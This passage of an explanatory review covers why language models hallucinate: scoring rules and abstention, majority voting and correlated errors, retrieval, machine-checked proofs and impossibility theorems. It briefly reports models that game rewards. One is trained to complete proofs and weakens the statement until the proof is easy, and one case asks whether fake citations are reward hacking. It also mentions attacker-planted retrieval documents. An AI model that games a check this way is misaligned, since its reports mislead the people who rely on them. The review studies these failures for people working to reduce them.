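Some exams, such as India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT, have worked this way, and according to Horokh and Rizzo's notes, Anthropic used a penalty of 1 in an evaluation in 2026. Kalai and colleagues want to go further by stating the penalty in the question itself, which they call an open rubric. The right penalty depends on the use, since inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the capacity of an elevator. If the penalty is secret, a model that answers more often will score higher under some penalties, and one that abstains more often will score higher under others. If the question states the penalty, one model can adapt and do well under all of them. Kalai and colleagues also want the main benchmarks to adopt open rubrics, because developers give little attention to specialised tests of hallucination.

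### An experiment with four models

In February 2026 the researchers tested whether open rubrics would encourage developers to adopt a simple method for reducing hallucinations. They gave the SimpleQA questions to four leading models of the time. Each model answered every question twice and then judged whether its two answers were consistent. If they were, it gave the first answer, and otherwise it abstained. Each cell in the table shows the result without this check and then with it. The error rate is the accuracy minus the score under an unstated penalty of 1.

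| Model | Wrong answers, no scoring rule stated | Accuracy, no scoring rule stated | Accuracy, model told to guess | Score, stated penalty of 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 28% → 9% | 71% → 61% | 71% → 73% | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 44% → 14% | 49% → 42% | 50% → 51% | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 47% → 15% | 49% → 36% | 49% → 51% | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30% → 20% | 37% → 34% | 46% → 47% | 0.14 → 0.17 |

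The check removed many more wrong answers than right ones. For example, GPT-5's share of correct answers fell by 7 percentage points, while its share of wrong answers fell by 30. But a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the check for all four models. Once the questions stated the scoring rule, the check improved every model's score at every penalty the researchers tried.

The improvement in accuracy when the models were free to guess came from a different method. Abstaining is pointless in that setting, so the researchers replaced the consistency check with a prompt asking the model to choose the better of its two answers. Much of the benefit comes from penalising errors at all, whether or not the model is told about the penalty. With an unstated penalty of 1, the check raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.28. Stating the penalty helped mainly when the check wasn't used,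 raising GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18.

When the instructions stated the higher penalties of 3 and 9 for a wrong answer, all four models scored below zero without the check, which is worse than a program that answered "I don't know" to every question. With a penalty of 3, a negative score means that a model was right on fewer than 75% of the questions it chose to answer. The models generally abstained more as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough.

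### Does scoring cause the problem?

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that the 2025 preprint gives two causes, a model's inability to retrieve a fact and its incentive to answer anyway, without separating them by experiment. To separate them, the study compares questions about obscure but real things with questions that have no answer. A model is about equally unable to answer either kind, but the honest response is different for each.

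The *Nature* experiment doesn't fill this gap, because the researchers changed the instructions and scoring of finished models and trained no new ones. They showed which methods a better scoring system would favour. The experiment could not test whether developers would respond by building models that hallucinate less.

Others have tested whether a different reward in training changes a model's behaviour. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes further training of small Qwen models with an all-or-nothing reward based on retrieved documents. This reduced hallucination in long answers by 43% in a model with 4 billion weights, compared with 29% for a rival reward called VeriScore. The trained models mostly dropped incorrect content and remained informative. So the choice of reward matters a good deal, although more than half of the hallucinations remained. The evidence is less clear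 for the usual method of training on human ratings, and *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes its effect on hallucination as still debated.

The bluntest published criticism is *Incentives or Ontology?* (2025), a sequel to Ackermann and Emanuilov's paper on the transformer. It argues that hallucination is inherent in the architecture and that changing incentives can at best make it less frequent. As evidence it cites an experiment in which a model kept hallucinating after the incentives were removed, and stopped only when the researchers added an external system to check its claims. But Theorem 1 already predicts that a model with only pretraining will hallucinate without any incentive to guess. The disagreement is about whether further training can teach the model itself to abstain. The *Nature* article, published four months later, does not cite this criticism,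 but it reports that GPT-5-mini had an error rate of 21% under one set of instructions and 77% under another, so the architecture alone does not determine the rate. Even at its most cautious, though, the model gave more wrong answers than right ones.

Kalai and colleagues' proof that hallucination is avoidable is also only partly reassuring. Their example of a system that never hallucinates combines a database of questions and answers with a calculator, and responds "I don't know" to everything else. This shows that errors are not logically necessary, but few people would want such a system as a chatbot. The preprint itself cites proofs that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training examples must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones.

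Another limitation is how the mathematics defines truth. In Kalai and Vempala's original framework, according to *Innovation* (2026), a fact is a statement that can occur in the source of the training text. A model trained on Wikipedia would therefore count as hallucinating whenever it produced a statement absent from Wikipedia, even a true one. In the 2026 version, *V* can include true statements that the source never contains. But this version still assumes that the source contains no falsehoods, so it doesn't cover a model that calls Napoleon short because most writers do. *Innovation* predicts that real error rates will be higher for this reason. A scoring rule that encourages abstention would not help much with such errors, because the model would have good statistical reason to be confident.

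### Would people accept a model that abstains?

Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow* predicts that users would abandon ChatGPT if it declined even 30% of their queries, and calls that figure a conservative estimate based on the preprint's analysis. But the preprint's 20% is a hypothetical rate for birthdays, not an estimate of how many ordinary queries a model can't answer. Many people ask a chatbot to rewrite an email or explain a well-known idea, which doesn't depend on a fact that appears once in the training data. The commercial worry is still reasonable. Wei Xing, an AI researcher at the University of Sheffield, said "Fixing hallucinations would kill the product" in a *Science* news story quoted in Slashdot's *AI hallucinates because it's trained to fake answers it doesn't know*.

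If Xing is right, hallucination will persist because companies and their customers prefer a model that guesses, which would make hallucination a choice and not an inherent flaw. The preference also depends on the setting, since someone planning a quiz night may want a guess, while a pharmacist checking a dose would rather hear that the model doesn't know.

Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely say how confident an answer should be, and that tests without a stated penalty therefore resemble real use more closely. As a partial solution, they propose putting the confidence threshold in the system message, the standing instructions that a developer writes for a model. A hospital could set a threshold of 90% once, and its staff would never have to mention it. This only works if the model follows the threshold, and the four models in the experiment followed high thresholds poorly.

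### Can a model tell when it doesn't know?

To abstain at the right moments, a model needs some signal that separates the questions it can answer correctly from those it can't. Kalai and Vempala cite several studies that found such signals in models' internal activity, in their probabilities and in their answers to follow-up questions. On OpenAI's website, Kalai and colleagues argue that judging confidence in an answer can take much less computation than answering correctly. A small model with no ability in Māori can easily decline a question in Māori, while a model with a little ability has to estimate whether its answer would be right.

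The signals are far from perfect. Mohsin and colleagues report that models systematically overestimate how likely they are to be right, most of all on rare facts, the kind the singleton result covers. Naru News' *If AI doesn't know, why won't it just say “I don't know”?* (2026) describes a possible mechanism that researchers at Anthropic found inside one of the company's models. A circuit that produces "I don't know" was active by default, and a signal for familiar names switched it off. If the name was familiar but the model lacked the fact, the signal could still switch the circuit off, and the model made up an answer.

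The consistency check does not rely on a model's stated confidence, but it catches only errors that change from one answer to the next. GPT-5 still answered about 14% of the questions wrongly with the check, in most cases presumably because it made the same mistake twice. The check also does not work on a model set to give the same answer every time.

Penalties alone can't correct a model's mistaken estimate of its confidence. Suppose a model is 95% confident in each of a group of answers, but only 70% of them are right. If it is told that a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 9, it should answer whenever its confidence exceeds 90%. It will follow that instruction and give all of the answers, and its average score will be 0.7 − 9 × 0.3 = −2 points.

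## The view that a dependable system can be built around an undependable model

A model that misjudges its own confidence will let some errors through, however heavily they are penalized. Some engineers therefore look for a remedy outside the model, and care less about whether it errs than whether its errors reach anyone. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Russinovich, Salem and colleagues agree with critics such as Marcus that hallucination is "fundamental to how these models operate", but they recommend building systems that catch it using fact-checking programs, several models working on the same question, filters and human reviewers.

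### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

The idea is older than modern AI. In 1956 the mathematician John von Neumann published *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*. His "organisms" were circuits, and he wanted to know how a circuit could compute correctly if each of its parts sometimes gave the wrong output. He proposed redundancy, in which several copies of a part do the same job and a voting part passes on the majority's output.

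Suppose a system takes the majority vote of three components, each of which errs 1% of the time, independently of the others. The majority is wrong only if at least two components err, which has a probability of 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%. The system therefore errs less than one-thirtieth as often as a single component.

This assumes that the voting part never errs. If it also fails 1% of the time, the output is wrong about 1% of the time, which is no better than using a single component. Von Neumann solved this by carrying each signal on a large bundle of wires and taking the value that most of the wires carried. Enough wires can make the error rate as low as desired, provided that each part errs less often than a threshold, which was about 1% in one of his designs. Systems built around language models avoid most of this difficulty because an ordinary program can count the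 votes, and it errs far less often than a model does.

The assumption of independence is harder to satisfy. Suppose a tenth of each component's errors are shared, so that all three go wrong together 0.1% of the time. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The majority is then wrong about 0.12% of the time, with 0.1% coming from shared errors and the rest from independent ones. Adding more components of the same kind reduces the independent part, but the total never falls below 0.1%.

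### A million moves without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes using voting to solve the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves. In the Apple study Marcus cited, a Claude model failed at the same puzzle with eight discs. The voting system used GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model that doesn't reason at length before answering.

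They gave each move to several fresh copies of the model, called agents. Each agent received the rules, a strategy for solving the puzzle, the previous move and the current position of the discs, and had to return the next move and the resulting position. The system accepted the first answer that was three votes ahead of every other, then passed the new position on for the next move.

If each reply is right with probability *p*, and all the wrong replies are identical, the right answer is the first to get *k* votes ahead with probability

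*p*ᵏ / (*p*ᵏ + (1 − *p*)ᵏ)

If one reply in a thousand is wrong, a single pass through the puzzle would contain about a thousand errors. Requiring a lead of two votes would reduce that to about one expected error in the whole puzzle. With a lead of three, the chance of any error falls to about 0.1%. Each further vote cuts the risk about a thousandfold, so a puzzle a thousand times as long would need a lead of only four. But the agents have to vote after every move. If each agent made many moves before the vote, two replies would hardly ever match, and the cost of running the system would grow exponentially with the number of moves per agent.

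The formula treats errors as independent, but they were not entirely so. In an early test, the researchers ran the model twice on each of 10,000 random moves, and it got none wrong both times. In the full puzzle, however, the first two votes were both wrong on more moves than chance would explain. Many of these errors came from replies that were very long or badly formatted, signs that the model had become confused. The system therefore discarded any reply that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format and requested another.

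Even so, move 10,241 took 18 votes. One peg held eleven discs, listed from bottom to top, with disc 14 at the bottom and disc 2 at the top. Some agents read the list from the wrong end and moved disc 13 onto the peg, as if disc 14 were on top. They disagreed about where to write disc 13 in the new list, which split their votes between two wrong answers, and the right answer eventually won. Meyerson and colleagues found no apparent reason why a few moves were so much harder than the rest. If most agents had made the same mistake on even one of those moves, more voting would have made the wrong answer more likely to win.

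The result weakens the case that errors must ruin any long task a language model does. It bears less on Marcus's claim that models generalise badly, because the researchers supplied the strategy. The puzzle also suited the method unusually well. A short list describes the whole position, each move has exactly one right answer, and a program can tell whether two answers match. The researchers knew every correct move, so they could measure the error rate beforehand. They distinguish executing a plan from having the insight to devise one, and they tested only execution at this scale. In a small preliminary experiment, agents also voted on how to break a task into parts, and they multiplied pairs of five-digit numbers without error. But conventional software can already do that multiplication, and work such as running a hospital is much harder to break into steps in advance.

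### When the voters make the same mistakes

Software engineers have known for decades that separately written programs don't necessarily fail independently. Some had hoped to make critical software reliable by having separate teams write the same program and using the majority's answer. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson published a test of this idea. Students at two American universities, working separately, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million inputs. The programs were good, and six never failed. But on 1,255 inputs more than one version failed, about ten times as many as independent errors would have produced, and on two inputs eight versions failed together.

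The students made the same mistakes without copying from one another, because some inputs were hard and several people had mishandled the same special cases. Shared difficulty of this kind can make voting much less effective even when the components have nothing else in common. Suppose each of three components errs 1% of the time overall, but half of its errors fall on the hardest 1% of inputs, where it is wrong half the time. On those inputs the majority is also wrong half the time, which adds 0.5% to the system's error rate. Voting therefore cuts the error rate by only about half, whereas it would cut it more than thirtyfold if the errors were independent.

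Language models have more in common than Knight and Leveson's students did, since their developers train them on much of the same text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. Among 349 models on a second leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even when those models came from different companies and had different designs.

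The comparison with chance probably exaggerates the problem. One wrong option is often more tempting than the others, to people as well as models. Mistakes in the answer key would also increase agreement, because two models that both gave the true answer would be counted as making the same error, and accurate models would do this most often. The figures also measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both err, not how often both err. Still, a system that accepted any answer two of these models agreed on would, on average, have accepted a wrong answer to 60% of the questions that both got wrong.

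The same correlation affects language models that judge other models' work. Kim and colleagues found that each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same one. Asking a single model repeatedly is riskier still, because this misses any mistake the model repeats, as the consistency check did in Kalai and colleagues' experiment. Developers can try to make errors less alike by rewording the question for each vote or by mixing models, but mixing will help less each year if the better models keep converging.

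### Looking the facts up

Voting among agents can't supply a fact that none of them has. If someone's birthday never appeared in the training text, a hundred agents can only guess it. Retrieval addresses this by searching a collection of documents for passages related to the question and giving them to the model, which answers from them instead of from memory. In *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*, Pesaranghader and Li (2026), two researchers at the Canadian bank CIBC, recommend retrieval especially for facts that change, because adding a document is easier than retraining a model.

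A system can also use retrieved documents to check an answer the model has already produced. In one example, the model gives the Bank of Canada's policy rate as 4.25%. The system looks up the bank's latest figure, finds 5.00%, and flags the answer.

Retrieval reduces the rate of hallucination but doesn't eliminate it, and it adds new failures. The search may miss the relevant document, or the document may be wrong. An attacker may even have planted it, as in the study that Mohsin and colleagues surveyed. Voting doesn't help when the document is false, because every model that reads it is exposed to the same source of error.

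The model can also mishandle a good source. Russinovich and colleagues give the example of a text on bacterial meningitis that calls for the antibiotic ceftriaxone together with a second drug, dexamethasone, to reduce complications. A model might summarise it as "Treat bacterial meningitis with 2g of ceftriaxone intravenously every 12 hours." A program that compared the summary with the source would find support for every word. To detect the missing drug, the program would have to identify which parts of the source matter.

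### Proofs that a program can check

Some tasks allow a much better check. In a proof assistant, such as Lean or Rocq, every step of a proof must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules, and a small program called the kernel tests each step. Checking a proof this way takes no ingenuity, even if finding it took a great deal. If a model produces an invalid step, the kernel rejects it and the model tries again, so the model's errors waste time and money but don't end up in the finished proof.

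Proof-checking programs let people rely on proofs they could never read. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude worked largely alone for 11 days and wrote a complete proof in 13 million lines of Lean, including 29,500 intermediate theorems. In November 2026, Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture more than 160 years old, became public. It runs to 17.4 million lines, and Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that six checking programs accepted it. Claude can still hallucinate, but the proofs are dependable because these programs checked them.

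The same method works on software. Programmers often test a library, a collection of code that other programs use, by feeding it random inputs and seeing whether it crashes. This is called fuzzing, and it checks only the inputs that are tried. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem that turned such tests into proofs for 123 open-source libraries. The researchers restated the behavior each test checks for as a mathematical property of the compiled program. Claude then wrote a proof of that property, and Rocq's kernel checked it.

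EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports a guarantee that the program, started from any of 239 points in the libraries, will exit normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion, on any input under 64 megabytes. The work took a few weeks. The Russian technology site OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proofs run to about 180 million lines and that Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

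The guarantee applies to a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running one thread of a self-contained program with a fixed amount of memory. It doesn't cover programs that run several threads at once, libraries loaded while the program is running, or faulty hardware. It also doesn't ensure that a library gives the right results, so a program could calculate every drug dose wrongly without ever crashing.

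In another experiment, testing found two bugs, both outside the code that had been proved correct. Ten AI agents had written lean-zip, a compression program, and proved that decompressing a compressed file of less than a gigabyte restores the original. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* recounts how a separate Claude agent attacked it with 105 million test runs. The agent found no memory errors in the verified code, but it did find one in the software that runs all Lean programs, which every Lean proof assumes to be correct. It also found that a 156-byte file could crash the part that opens archives, about which nothing had been proved. The file listed its contents as several exabytes, and the program tried to reserve that much memory.

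### Proving the wrong thing

A kernel can check that a statement follows from the assumptions, but not that it is the statement somebody wanted to prove. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) write in *The proof is in the spec* that "a valid proof of the wrong property is still the wrong result." They work for Runtime Verification, which sells this kind of checking, so they have an interest in stressing how much skill it takes, but the examples support them.

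*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives one example. A basic theorem of calculus implies that a continuous curve over a closed interval has a highest point, meaning that some point is at least as high as all the others. If a translator into Lean reverses the order of two phrases, the statement becomes "for every point, some point is at least as high". This is true of any curve, because each point is as high as itself. Lean accepts both versions as well-formed, and the second is trivial to prove.

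A translation can even make a false claim provable. *FaithformBench* (2026), a benchmark by Cornish and colleagues, contains the false step that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The right answer is 45, since adding 2 to the exponent multiplies the result by 9. A translation model called Kimina wrote the step in Lean but declared *x* to be a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and in logic anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the translated step can be proved. Among the models trained specially for translation, those best at translating correct steps were also the most likely to hide errors this way.

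Such mistakes are common enough to matter. Novaknown reports that about 38 of 290 machine-checked files accompanying OpenAI's mathematics papers did not state the theorem the paper claimed. Tolmach and Klaus cite an agent whose formal statements passed Lean's automatic checks 89.5% of the time but matched the intended meaning only 60.5%. In another study they cite, language models acting as judges missed a quarter of the faulty specifications. Rewarding a model for completing proofs also encourages it to weaken the statement until it is easy to prove.

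Developers can reduce this risk by not having the model write the specification. In the project with Theorem, the properties came from existing tests, and the proofs concerned the compiled programs instead of a model's description of them. Developers can also test a specification against existing software. According to OpenNET, the same project produced an interpreter for part of the Python language and proved that it followed a formal description of Python. The researchers then ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both the new interpreter and the standard one. The results matched in 99.95% of cases, and the differences were known edge cases.

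### Which tasks have a cheap check

A good check has to take much less effort than doing the task well, and it has to fail for different reasons than the model does. Few tasks have a check that fully meets both conditions.

| Task | Cheap check | What can still go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prove a theorem | A proof assistant | The formal statement differs from the intended one |
| Write code that doesn't crash | A proof about the compiled program | It gives wrong results, or runs in conditions the proof leaves out |
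| Cite a paper | Looking it up | The paper exists but doesn't support the claim |
| Summarise a treatment guideline | Comparing each statement with the guideline | The summary leaves out something vital |
| Recognise an object in an unfamiliar scene | None that is much easier than the task | The checker is fooled by the same scene |

Even within software, the usual automated tools catch only a narrow range of bugs. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with programs that break unwritten rules about how they should behave, such as an online shop that refunds the same order twice. The program doesn't crash, so those tools miss the bug, and someone first has to state the rule that an order gets at most one refund.

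A person can do the checking where no program can, although Russinovich and colleagues warn that reviewers tire and come to trust the machine. The time available also matters. The proofs for the 123 libraries took weeks, which was acceptable because nobody had to wait for them before using the software, but a car's computer has a fraction of a second to identify what is in front of it. When Rocq rejects a proof, nothing happens until the model finds a better one. A car is still moving when its checker rejects the computer's decision, and braking is not always safe.

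## What the impossibility proofs show

The theorems in *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) are correct, but they imply much less about chatbots than the title suggests. People usually have this paper in mind when they say mathematicians have proved hallucination inevitable, whether the proposed fix is training or outside checks.

### A truth built to contradict every model

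Defining truth for real sentences is very hard, so Xu and colleagues work in a simplified "formal world" where every input *s*, which can be any string of characters, has exactly one correct output, *f*(*s*). The function *f*, which they call the ground truth, is computable, meaning that some program could produce each correct output in a finite time. The model is also a computable function. Its developers can train it on as many inputs and correct outputs as they like, and it changes as it receives more examples. It hallucinates with respect to *f* if, at every stage of training, its output is wrong for at least one input.

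This definition is much broader than the usual one. A model meets it if it gives a wrong output for even one of infinitely many inputs, however implausible or hesitant that output is. "I don't know" also counts as wrong, unless it is the one correct output.

The proof uses diagonalisation, which Georg Cantor introduced in the nineteenth century to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. It starts with a list of models, in which each stage of a model's training has its own entry, and a list of all possible questions. Imagine a table with every model's answer to every question. One corner of it might look like this:

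| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model 1 | **yes** | yes | no |
| Model 2 | no | **no** | no |
| Model 3 | no | yes | **yes** |
| Ground truth | no | yes | no |

The ground truth, in the last row, reverses the bold answers on the diagonal. Model 1 is therefore wrong about question 1, model 2 about question 2, and so on. The ground truth is computable, because a program can run the *k*th model on the *k*th question and reverse the answer. One such list can include all existing models, because their running time grows no faster than a power of the input's length and a program can list every model of that kind.

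Xu and colleagues make each model err infinitely often by giving the *k*th question an answer that differs from those of the first *k* models. This requires more than two possible answers, but outputs can be any string. Model 1 is then wrong about every question, and model 2 about every question from the second onwards. A list of models can also contain just one, so for any computable model there is a ground truth on which it keeps making errors, however long it trains. A model that checks its own reasoning is still a computable model, so checking cannot rid it of hallucination.

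Banerjee, Agarwal and Singla reach a similar conclusion from Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the halting problem in *LLMs Will Always Hallucinate, and We Need to Live With This* (2024). The halting problem asks whether a given program will ever stop, and Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no program can answer this correctly in every case. An advantage of this version is that the question of whether a program stops wasn't invented to defeat a particular model. Banerjee and colleagues also argue that every stage of a model's work, from collecting training data to generating text, has a non-zero probability of producing hallucinations, but a non-zero probability can be as small as one in a trillion.

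### Which truth, and which systems?

Xu and colleagues' proof starts with a list of models and then constructs a truth, *f*, that each model gets wrong. This establishes that each model fails in some possible world, which need not be ours. In the constructed world, the correct answer to "Is a shark a fish or a mammal?" may be a string of gibberish that no model on the list output. Xu and colleagues apply the result to real models on the grounds that the formal world is part of the real one, but *f* need not describe anything real.

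The result is trivial for a single finished program. A pocket calculator "hallucinates" with respect to the function that adds two numbers and then adds 1. The theorem is interesting only because it covers learning. No training procedure can learn every computable function from examples, however many it gets. The computer scientist E. Mark Gold proved a similar result in 1967. This limit is inherent to anything that learns by computation, which includes people if a brain does nothing that a computer couldn't do in principle.

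Xu and colleagues also name real tasks that current models can't do. If a model's running time grows no faster than a power of the input's length, it can't list every string of *n* letters from a two-letter alphabet once *n* is large, because there are 2ⁿ of them, more than a trillion when *n* is 40. It also can't determine the truth of every statement in Presburger arithmetic, which has whole numbers and addition but not multiplication. The time this takes can grow as a double exponential of the statement's length, so adding layers or training data doesn't help. These are real limits on what a model can work out, but a model that recognises such a task can respond that it is too big, which is not a hallucination in the usual sense.

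Later accounts often lose these distinctions. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, takes the theorem about individual models to confirm that present and future ones "will always exhibit some form of hallucination". But the theorem shows only that each model gets some possible ground truth wrong, which need not be the actual one.

### Infinitely many errors can be rare

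Unlike Kalai and Vempala's theorem about calibrated models, the diagonal proofs don't give a minimum error rate. Infinitely many errors can still be a tiny share of the answers people receive. Suppose people ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that gets the first 20 questions right and every later one wrong makes infinitely many errors, but a user would get a wrong answer less than once in a million questions.

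Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) turn this observation into a theorem in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*. They allow each input a set of acceptable outputs instead of a single correct one. They first prove a stronger impossibility result by constructing one ground truth on which every computable model errs infinitely often. They then prove that, for any ground truth and any mix of questions, a certain training method can push the probability of a wrong answer below any chosen level, given enough good examples. The two results are compatible because the remaining errors fall on inputs that rarely come up.

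The method uses a deliberately crude program, the Rote Memorizer, which stores each question in its training data with the answer. If the same question comes up again, the program repeats the stored answer. Otherwise, it outputs a blank. Questions longer than some length must be rare, and with enough examples, the training data will include nearly all the common shorter ones.

"Enough" is an impractically large number, however. If 99.5% of questions have at most ten characters, drawn from 26 letters and a space, the formula in the proof requires about 4.5 × 10¹⁹ examples for 99% confidence that fewer than 1% of answers are wrong. Suzuki and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, any method that makes no assumptions about the structure of language needs exponentially more data as questions get longer. So the theorem shows that diagonalisation doesn't prevent developers from making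 hallucination negligible, but not that they can do so in practice. Suzuki and colleagues conclude that if a model hallucinates often, the cause is its data or its algorithm.

The theorem assumes that every answer in the training data is acceptable and that the training questions are drawn at random from the same mix of questions the model will face later. Bowen Xu (2025), who did not work on the diagonal proof, disputes the second assumption in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*. He agrees that more data can reduce errors if the future resembles the training data, but argues that an intelligent system has to work even when it doesn't. He uses Bertrand Russell's example of a turkey that is fed at the same time every day, concludes that it always will be, and is then slaughtered.

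Bowen Xu distinguishes false memorisation, where a model's output contradicts its training data, from false generalisation to cases outside the data. He argues that developers can in principle correct the first, but that the second is inevitable. He doesn't accept abstention as a solution, because a system given 1 + 1 = 2 and *x* × 2 = *x* + *x* should be able to work out 1 × 2, even if it has never been given the answer. Training a second model to detect false answers wouldn't solve the problem either, because the detector would also have to generalise to new cases.

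This is essentially David Hume's point about induction, and Bowen Xu accepts that it applies to people too. The argument shows only that nobody can guarantee correct answers in an open world, not that an error is certain or how often errors happen. It also exposes the weak point of Suzuki and colleagues' theorem, whose guarantee no longer holds once people start asking a different mix of questions.

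### What abstention costs

If a blank counts as abstention, the Rote Memorizer never hallucinates, even with very little data, because all its other outputs come from correct training examples. More data only lets it answer more questions. Xu and colleagues concede that a model may decline any number of questions. Their conclusion applies only to a model that eventually answers something outside its training data, and even then the proof shows only that there is some formal world in which that answer is wrong.

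If a system may abstain, the problem therefore becomes coverage, or how many questions it can answer without ever being wrong. Imamura (2026) addresses this in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* with a classical result from logic. In a formal theory of arithmetic that includes multiplication, some statements can be proved, some can be refuted, and some can be neither proved nor refuted. No program that always stops can answer "yes" to every provable statement and "no" to every refutable one. If such a program is never wrong, it must abstain on some statements that could be proved or refuted.

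A program could search through all possible proofs until it finds either a proof or a refutation of a given statement. It would eventually settle every statement that has one or the other, but it would run forever on the rest. No program could calculate in advance a time limit that would always be long enough for the statements the search can settle. A model working with a proof assistant has the same problem, because a proof may still exist when its search fails.

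This theorem doesn't apply to Presburger arithmetic, because an algorithm can determine whether any statement in it is true, given enough time. Imamura also stresses that the result concerns the worst case and doesn't estimate how often real systems hallucinate. A system could answer nearly everything people ask and abstain only on statements nobody would think of.

### Learning to speak without knowing the language

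Another group of theorems deals more with how a model learns from text, using a game that goes back to Gold. An adversary secretly picks a language, meaning a set of strings, from a possibly infinite list of candidates. One can think of the chosen language as the set of all true statements. The adversary then presents its strings one by one, in any order, eventually including every one. In Gold's version, the player has to name the language and, from some point on, always name it correctly.

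This is impossible even for quite simple lists. For example, suppose the candidates are the whole numbers from −1 upwards, those from −2 upwards, and so on, plus the set of all whole numbers, negative and positive. The adversary shows numbers from −1 upwards until the player guesses the set that starts at −1, which the player must eventually do because that set could be the correct answer. Then the adversary shows −2 and continues upwards until the player guesses the set that starts at −2, and so on. The player keeps changing the guess forever and never settles on the correct answer, the set of all whole numbers.

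In *Language Generation in the Limit*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) changed the player's task from naming the language to producing new members of it. From some point on, the player must produce nothing else. This is easy in the example, because any positive number larger than those shown so far belongs to every candidate set. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that the task is possible for every countable list of infinite languages, even though nobody tells the player whether an answer was right.

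*On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) gives a short description of their algorithm. At step *n*, the algorithm keeps a chain of candidates that contain all the strings shown so far, each candidate lying inside the one before it. It then picks a new string from the last candidate in the chain that is among the first *n* on the list. Eventually the true language joins the chain for good. Every candidate after it in the chain lies inside it, so every string the algorithm picks from then on is valid.

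So learning from correct examples alone doesn't make falsehoods inevitable, even against an adversary. But the algorithm avoids them by choosing from smaller and smaller parts of the language. In the example, the player who gives only large positive numbers is never wrong, but leaves out all the negative numbers.

In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) asked whether a generator could avoid falsehoods and also cover the whole language. For most lists it can't. In the example, it would have to be able to output −1,000,000 if the true language is the set of all whole numbers, but not if the true language starts at −5, and it can never be sure which it is. They proved that a generator that writes one token at a time, as language models do, can achieve both aims only when the player could also have named the language. Allowing it to leave out a finite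 number of strings doesn't help, at least if its range of outputs eventually stops changing. But Jon Kleinberg and Fan Wei later found an algorithm that eventually makes no errors and still covers a substantial fraction of the language.

The result changes if the examples include falsehoods labelled as such. Kalavasis and colleagues show that a generator can then avoid errors and cover the whole language, for any countable list of candidate languages. They see this as theoretical support for post-training, which can supply such labels.

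*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) gives a frequency of errors, which the earlier results do not. It shows that for any error rate above zero, such as 10%, and any share of the language up to a half, such as 30%, there is a collection of languages for which a generator can achieve both figures but can't improve on either. Its error rate can't fall below 10% even if it covers almost none of the language, and its coverage can't rise above 30% however many errors it makes. Errors are therefore both unavoidable and frequent for such a collection. But Kleinberg and Mullainathan's theorem rules this out for every countable list of languages, so the collection must be too large to list, and some of its languages must be ones that no program can recognise. It is unclear whether the facts people ask chatbots about resemble such a collection.

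### Detecting falsehoods automatically

*(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) proves that detecting a model's hallucinations from correct examples alone is exactly as hard as naming the true language, and so usually impossible. The detector, a separate program, receives the same stream of examples as the generator and can examine everything the model might output. It has to decide whether any of those outputs lie outside the true language. In the example with whole numbers, a model that might output any of them hallucinates if the true set starts at −5, but not if the set contains every whole number. A detector that receives only true members can't reliably tell the two cases apart.

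(Karbasi and colleagues' own example is mistaken, though this doesn't affect the theorem. They say that no detector exists when the candidates are the multiples of 1, of 2, of 3 and so on. But the smallest number in each set identifies it, and the adversary has to show that number eventually.)

Detection is always possible with labelled falsehoods, but only in a weak sense. The detector reports that the model doesn't hallucinate until it receives a statement labelled false that the model might output. Every possible statement eventually arrives with a label, so the detector is right in the end. In practice, this amounts to a very long answer key, and a clean report means little until the key covers the subjects that matter. The impossibility result doesn't cover detectors that use other information, such as labelled data about the model's internal activity or a trusted reference work.

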